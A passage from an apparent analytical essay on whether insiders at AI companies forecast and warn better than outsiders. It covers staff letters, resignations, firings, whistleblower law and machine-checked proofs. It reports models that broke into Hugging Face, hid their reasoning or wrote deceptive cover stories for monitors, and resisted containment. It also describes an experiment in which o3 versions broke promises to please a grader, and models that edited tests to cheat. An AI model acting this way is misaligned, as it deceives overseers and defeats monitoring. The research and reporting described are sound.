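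Access then widened, mainly for people who do security work. In August, Anthropic made the model available through its security product and announced plans to expand its verification programme for cybersecurity users (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists three routes to the version released on November 9: verification for cybersecurity, verification for life sciences, and the security product for large customers. Organisations that do general software or knowledge work have no route. On November 30, Anthropic also opened Mythos to verified American public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

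By the end of November 2026, the gap looked different from April's. Anyone could pay to use the model underlying Mythos 5.2, sold as Fable 5.2 at the same price per word. The fear that the summer's models would be the last on general sale had not come true. For released models, safeguards had become a more important cause of the gap than non-release. A researcher testing whether models can attack computer networks might get past the safeguards by applying for verification, but one studying whether models lie to their users had no obvious programme to apply to. Non-release still mattered, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were describing much stronger models that neither company had released.

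### Whether access improves forecasts

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, argued in December 2024 that industry leaders did not make better forecasts than outsiders, even though they see new models months early. The press had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Insiders who had predicted that larger models would keep improving now said that the future lay in letting models compute for longer before they answer. Very little new information had come out to justify the reversal, so the three computer scientists took it as a reason not to trust the industry's forecasts. They wrote that industry leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us" and had a financial interest in the stories they told. They also did not think that insiders deserved deference for their technical skill, since universities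 had just as much of it.

The evidence since then doesn't fit this argument well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

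Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who is not an insider, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

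Outsiders did much better at predicting a year of progress on some AI benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people forecast scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Their forecasts were 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

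The leaders' good results also deserve less weight because forecasting panels usually have to give a number for a fixed date, whereas executives make looser statements in interviews, which are easier to score generously. The scoring is also lenient if it allows up to 18 months for something promised in six.

Narayanan and colleagues were right about other things. They said it was too early to conclude that scaling up models had stopped working, and Todd finds that larger training runs have continued to improve them. They expected rapid gains from letting models compute for longer when answering, and thought that better models would not quickly change the economy. Large effects on output and employment had not appeared by October 2026, although AI companies' revenue grew faster than most forecasters had expected. But a reader who took their advice and ignored the industry's forecasts in favour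 of the superforecasters' would have been further from the truth.

### Anthropic's forecasts of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic made an unusually specific forecast, telling the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the analysis, gave the company some credit for committing to a date but put the chance that it was right at about 6%. He proposed calling the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI was obviously incapable of such things as fully automating AI research. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to judge the forecast by that test.

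Greenblatt's main reason for doubt was a trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that trend continued, models would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they reached that level in April. Anthropic may still prove to have been far too optimistic, but progress was faster than the public trend Greenblatt relied on.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores many people's forecasts, rates this false "in the relevant sense" and objects that the number of lines is a poor measure anyway. By the autumn of 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's own engineers committed, so Amodei's privileged access may have made his forecast worse by leading him to generalise from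 what he saw at work.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treats the episode as some evidence that Amodei makes overly aggressive predictions, and says a greater concern is that he will not plainly admit when they fail. It still accepts specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. This distinction is reasonable because those claims concern tests that staff have already run, while a forecast about the whole industry depends on many things they have not seen.

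Amodei has since made forecasts that are easier to meet. In February 2026, according to the compilation site Frontier Voices, he was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a decade. This is consistent with his earlier date, but nobody can call it wrong until 2036.

### Access or optimism

The leaders may have forecast well because of what they knew or because they were optimists in a period of fast progress. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. Such people would have predicted fast progress even if they had never seen an unreleased model. If progress had stalled, the same optimism would have made their forecasts the least accurate.

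The size of the errors also counts against access as the main explanation. Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier. A lead of 2.5 months, or even six, could not have corrected much of that error. He attributes his mistakes to doubting whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last and to misjudging how steady progress shows up in benchmark scores. Anyone could have reconsidered both using public data. He had corrected both by the end of 2025, after which his forecasts became more accurate.

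Some bullish outsiders forecast about as well as the leaders did. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group that included a former OpenAI employee but worked outside the AI companies, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. By October 2026, events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

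Insiders with similar access also disagree. On a panel with Amodei, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that AI would have human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. He argued that progress would be harder in the natural sciences, where people need experiments to check an answer. Each man sees only his own company's models, but they disagree largely about how far success in coding and mathematics will carry over to other fields, which neither can yet settle with his company's private data.

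Access should help most with short-range forecasts. A lead of 2.5 months covers most of the period in a three-month forecast, but only about 7% of it in a three-year forecast. An employee who says that the next model will be much better at finding software flaws deserves considerable trust, because they may be describing a model that already exists. Their predicted date for superintelligence deserves little more trust than one from an outsider with an equally good forecasting record.

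A direct test would be to ask employees and equally optimistic outsiders to forecast results on the same benchmarks, some three months ahead and others three years ahead. If access matters, the employees should be clearly more accurate at three months, and their advantage should be much smaller at three years.

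## Staff warnings about unreleased models

Employees of frontier companies issued a series of public warnings in the second half of 2026. More than 1,100 of them signed an open letter in July. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, the writer of OpenAI's safety reports had left by early October, and both publicly explained why. In November, more than two dozen unnamed sources described the companies' unreleased models to Axios. Their account was much more specific about the models than the earlier warnings, which came mostly from named people and dealt with AI development in general.

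### The July letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down.

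SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries.

The letter contained no evidence of its own. Readers could check the names, and Hugging Face had independently detected the breach and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. But readers could check the claim that AI might soon automate AI research only against what the companies chose to publish, such as Anthropic's statement in June that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its own software.

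The number of signatures is hard to interpret. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of July 28. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these low percentages don't show that everyone else disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without opposing their employer.

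The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noted from comments some of them published. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outside critic who thinks the danger is much greater than the letter suggests, complained that readers and signatories could understand its wording differently. A reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right way to get so many important people to sign. The ambiguity makes the letter poor evidence of what any particular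 signatory had seen.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He called their safety work inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, but not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

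Coxon said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press. Outsiders cannot hear those conversations, but two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him under their own names within a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing models, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Their support makes it unlikely that Coxon invented or misread his colleagues' fears, but it does not show that the fears are justified.

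Coxon's claim that the companies were acting irresponsibly depended less on what he had seen. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would force it to do so later. An outsider who has studied how companies behave under competition could make the same prediction. Coxon also said that models routinely recognise when someone is testing them. Readers could partly check this, because Anthropic had already reported signs of it in Mythos Preview.

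Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate that he posted without a calculation. Fortune (2026) compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than those researchers were. But they gave roughly similar figures four years before the models of 2026 existed, so his estimate may be based more on general arguments about AI than on anything he has seen at Anthropic.

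His access matters much more to his statement, elsewhere in the post, that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", because someone in his job would almost certainly know if one existed.

Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he does not gain if the company's value rises. According to Fortune (2026), this protected him from the charge that he was speaking for money. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so the protection is incomplete, but a post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their price.

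David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3, when he explained it in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He objected to "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He proposed that AI companies run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its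 safety and security practices.

Readers can check more of Robinson's argument than of Coxon's, because OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment openly and its launch dates and safety reports are public. But they cannot check whether the hurry led staff to skip tests or soften findings, which Robinson was in an excellent position to know. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, so there may be no single document that would prove him right or wrong.

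### The Axios report of November 24

The people who spoke to Mills for Axios in November were familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely.

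Axios published no transcripts, test scores or incident counts with these claims, but other evidence supports some of them. Unreleased models had already produced mathematical proofs that outsiders could check. This is good evidence that they are more capable than the public versions, but not that they are harder to control. An unreleased model also took part in the Hugging Face breach, so containment had failed at least once.

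Three former OpenAI safety researchers had also described the problem with hidden reasoning, under their own names. In an open letter of October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. One of the three had investigated why this had happened with OpenAI's Astra models. They also quoted the company's chief scientist, who had said publicly that the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

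The most important claim, that the models are almost impossible to contain, has the least support. It could mean that a model escaped once in a thousand attempts from a computer that testers had deliberately secured badly, or that it escaped most of the time from the most secure system the company could build. The first case would call for better security, while the second would be a strong reason to stop training. A company could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the number of attempts, the number of escapes and the safeguards in place, without explaining how the model got out.

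Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had seen the tests. Mills quotes some people from outside the two companies on whether to keep training. Insiders may have heard the results from colleagues, so two dozen accounts could be based on a handful of experiments.

Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher told Mills that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then fail. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give the public only products built for particular fields, such as science or business. That might prevent some misuse, but it would make warnings about those models much harder to check, because outsiders would no longer get the models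 even after a delay.

Neither company disputed the description of its models in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training, which is also an objection to keeping models in house. The lack of a denial is only weak confirmation, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products and lose little if investors believe they have a very powerful model.

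### Access as proof, employment as disqualification

Some people treated the speakers' access as proof. After Coxon resigned, Axios argued that because insiders see unreleased models, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously". The same article called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". These judgements are compatible, since a warning nobody can check may still be a good reason to demand the evidence. But Axios went further in its interview with Coxon, describing him as one of several people who had seen AI's peak capabilities up close and were warning that "what they saw could end humanity". Coxon had talked mostly about how hard future models would be to monitor and what companies would do under pressure, so the article presented a conclusion he had reached partly by argument as something he had witnessed.

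Other people dismissed the warnings because of who gave them. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, described this distrust on September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation. Anthropic's leaders were warning that AI might destroy humanity while the company prepared to sell shares at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. He and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown brokered by those companies could preserve their lead.

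Another investor, Gavin Baker, had no doubt that Anthropic's chief executive was sincere, but observed that the rules he proposed would also benefit Anthropic's business. Baker's version of the objection is more reasonable than one that assumes the danger is invented, because suspicion of a motive is a reason to examine the proposed rules carefully but not evidence that a model is safe.

The sceptical computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, and such errors are a fair reason for caution. But this is only one case, and company leaders have since forecast AI progress more accurately than most sceptics.

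The distrust extends to outsiders who have had access. Olson notes that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders who focus on existential risk. Industry sceptics cited many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic as a reason to reject METR as an independent evaluator.

These ties deserve scrutiny, but dismissing everyone who has them would exclude nearly everyone who has seen an unreleased model. Companies control access, so almost all of these people work for a company, used to work for one or have an agreement with one. Better evidence would help more than looking for witnesses without ties, because readers can judge a test result even if they distrust the person who reports it.

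### What leaving does to a person's evidence

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In their letter, published the same day, Korbak and colleagues instead called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense" and wanted the company to let them keep raising concerns.

Lawfare argued in 2024, after Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe had left OpenAI, that a resignation can itself be evidence. By its reasoning, people who believe that AI risk is deadly serious give up a great deal by leaving the company where they can do most about it, so they would leave only if they had concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety work.

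A resignation is less convincing when the person moves to a competitor, because they can continue the same work there. Leike signed the July letter as an employee of Anthropic. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he gave up more. Bengio's appeal may also make future resignations harder to interpret, because outsiders will not know whether someone left after discovering something alarming at work or after being persuaded by an essay that anyone could read.

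People who leave also stop getting inside information about new models. Coxon resigned two months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its latest public model, so anyone who has used it may now know more than he does about what it can do. His knowledge of how Anthropic trains models and what its managers fear will go out of date more slowly. The loss may hardly matter for long-range questions. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and a year later helped write *AI 2027*, which has turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts.

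In return, former employees can speak more freely and attract less suspicion. Miles Brundage, who later led *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said at the time that he wanted more independence and had found that people dismissed warnings from within the industry as hype.

If many worried employees followed Bengio's advice, those who stayed would on average be less worried. Staff surveys would then become more reassuring even if the models were no safer, and fewer people inside would be looking for problems. Bengio's advice makes most sense for someone whose managers already ignore their warnings and who has a strong argument from public evidence. The only person checking a dangerous model can probably do more good by staying.

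### What staff may reveal

Two kinds of contract limit what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's private information, and usually still binds them after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Someone bound only by confidentiality can say "I think this company is dangerous" but cannot publish the log they base that opinion on. This helps explain why the public warnings of 2026 gave so little evidence for their many conclusions.

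In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, under threat of losing their shares in the company. The employees were also forbidden to mention that the agreements existed. Before the report, outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction. OpenAI soon said it would not enforce these terms.

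A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered too little protection because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while nobody had yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles, which AI for Less Suffering summarises:

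- Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk.
- They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns.
- They would support a culture in which staff can criticise risks openly, including to regulators and the public.
- They would not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

The last principle would have given staff the most freedom to support a warning with evidence, but is also the hardest for a company to accept. An employee may wrongly decide that other channels have failed, and may publish details that help attackers or competitors.

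California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made a more cautious version of these ideas law. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed about the investigation.

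The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across something alarming while doing other work may have to rely on older laws about reporting illegal conduct. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Covered employees are protected when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to deal with the problem, but not when they give the same information to a journalist, an outside researcher or the public.

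SB 53 would therefore not cover most of the warnings of 2026. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, posted on social media and was mainly worried about the future. The law also offers no protection to any current employee who gave Axios confidential details.

Reporting a danger to a manager is safer, but the manager may do nothing. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees had raised this months before the Hugging Face breach. According to the lawmakers, citing The New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress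 in August.

This was a better warning than any of the public ones. It identified a specific weakness, and the breach followed within months. OpenAI later replayed the breach with new monitors and said the monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests the employees were right about what was missing. If outsiders had known of the warning when the employees gave it, they could have used the outcome to judge how reliable the company's staff are.

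### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR, which was examining the breach from outside. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. Each researcher described a different reason, and they answered the accusations in their letter and their own posts.

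| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
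| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI disputes this account. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo with NPR stating that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including that it continue working with outside evaluators.

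The House Democrats' letter also cited press reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. Redwood had worked with METR on the outside investigation, so contact with a Redwood researcher is not suspicious in itself. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the three researchers or confirmed the accusation.

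The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which fits neither side's account very well. OpenAI accuses them of breaking information rules, while they say they were doing their jobs and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without seeing the policies in force at the time and any surviving messages. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. OpenAI could answer without revealing anything about its models, or show the evidence to someone both sides trust.

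In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him after he removed the sensitive details from a document on safety and security and shared it with outside researchers. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his account that such sharing was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027–2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that an earlier memo about security was a major reason for firing him.

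In both cases, former employees say they followed the customs of the time and learned only afterwards that the company considered their conduct a violation. They may be wrong about the customs, but their colleagues also have to guess unless OpenAI states clearly what staff may discuss with outside researchers. Korbak and colleagues asked it to do so. Until it does, cautious employees will probably say less, even about things that aren't confidential, and researchers like Shlegeris, who keep up with the companies partly by talking to their staff, will learn less from them.

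## What laboratories publish and what outsiders can check

If staff become more cautious about talking to outside researchers, the researchers will depend more on what the companies publish. These publications will be more useful if researchers can check them without access to the company's models. Anyone can check a computer-readable mathematical proof, whoever wrote it, but outsiders can rarely verify a table of safety test results without running the model.

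### Proofs from unreleased models

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

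None of these checks required access to Claude. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement its author typed in, so somebody still has to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than reading the proof. The insider in the earlier example gave a false warning for 30% of harmless models, whereas a proof that has passed these checks is almost certainly correct, so it doesn't matter whether the person who announces it owns shares in Anthropic.

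Outside experts can also check an attack on a cryptographic scheme, though they may have to work through it themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A scheme that should take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break would then take 2<sup>64</sup>, which a well-funded attacker could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that it works.

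OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 6, 2026 are harder to check. An unreleased model wrote them, and they offer full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 for mathematicians to read. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three is probably a poor guide to the number of faulty papers, since nobody could have read hundreds of them carefully in a day.

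DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. Nearly fifty years earlier, the two computer scientists and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using its proof. That process depends on scarce human attention, which a flood of unreadable proofs could exhaust. The objection is serious for the manuscripts without proof code, because until somebody reads them, there is little more than OpenAI's word that they are right. It has less force against using a machine-checked proof as evidence of what a model can do. Even if no human ever understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the system that produced it did something no mathematician had managed in more than 150 years.

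Readers can learn little from proofs about how often a model fails, because companies publish its successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is more useful than any single manuscript for judging what the model could do with a new problem, but to calculate it, readers have to rely on the company for the total number of problems.

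Anthropic also reported that the HAWK attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage. Outsiders can't tell from the attack itself whether the true cost was ten times higher. The difference matters for risk, because fewer criminal groups could afford $1 million than $100,000. Outsiders also can't tell from a proof how much of the work a person did. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end, but only Alpöge and Anthropic can see the full exchange.

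Outsiders can learn even less about safety from proofs. One example is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim that it is safe covers everything it might do, including in situations nobody has tested. Outsiders therefore no longer have to take the staff's word that unreleased models are extremely capable, but they still have to rely on the staff to tell them whether anyone can control those models.

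### Experiments on unreleased versions of o3

Many questions about risk concern how training changes a model, and researchers often need the developer's material to answer them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to be reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, even when its users or developers want something else. This tendency is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that cares only about its score behaves just like one that shares their aims.

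They got around this by making models believe that the grader and another party wanted different things. They trained one copy of a model on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. Half described a grader that rewarded a particular coding style, and half described users who preferred the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style:

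gap = (rate when the grader wants the style and users do not) − (rate when users want the style and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences over users'. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Models made this inference in preliminary trials with one party at a time.

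Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one training run. None had received safety training. The researchers tested conflicts between every pair of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law over three harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. This took 144 retrained copies, 36 for each version. Later versions more often followed the style the grader favoured. Behaviour changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two of the others, so the trend was not simply that later versions followed any document more closely.

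The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
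|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. It usually lied when the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The 87% was also close to its rate before it had learned from any of the documents. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

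On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and sometimes uncertain. All the evidence comes from a single training run. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used.

An outsider could not have done this experiment. OpenAI never released the intermediate versions, and a public account doesn't let users retrain a model's weights on invented documents. Even Apollo's researchers depended on the company, since an OpenAI employee carried out most of the training. Apollo's involvement and OpenAI's willingness to publish an unflattering result about its own training offer some reassurance. The result would be more convincing if a second outside group measured the same four versions.

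Outsiders can repeat part of the work on models whose weights anyone can download. Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained separate copies to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and the method mostly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

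They also tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing coding tests until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

Similar results from outsiders would confirm that the method can detect a known tendency and that training which rewards cheating can make a model give more weight to its grader. They would not show whether OpenAI's training had this effect on o3, because the effect may depend on the tasks and graders the company used. An academic group could run reinforcement learning on an open-weight model and measure the model at intervals, but probably with far less computing power than OpenAI.

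A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the set-up was poor. The open-weight experiments can therefore make the o3 result more believable but do little to refute it, because OpenAI could attribute a failed replication to differences in the model or the method, and no outsider could show otherwise.

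### OpenAI's perplexity data

A company can also publish its internal measurements and let outsiders analyse them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist did this for pretraining, during which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the measure is:

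log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

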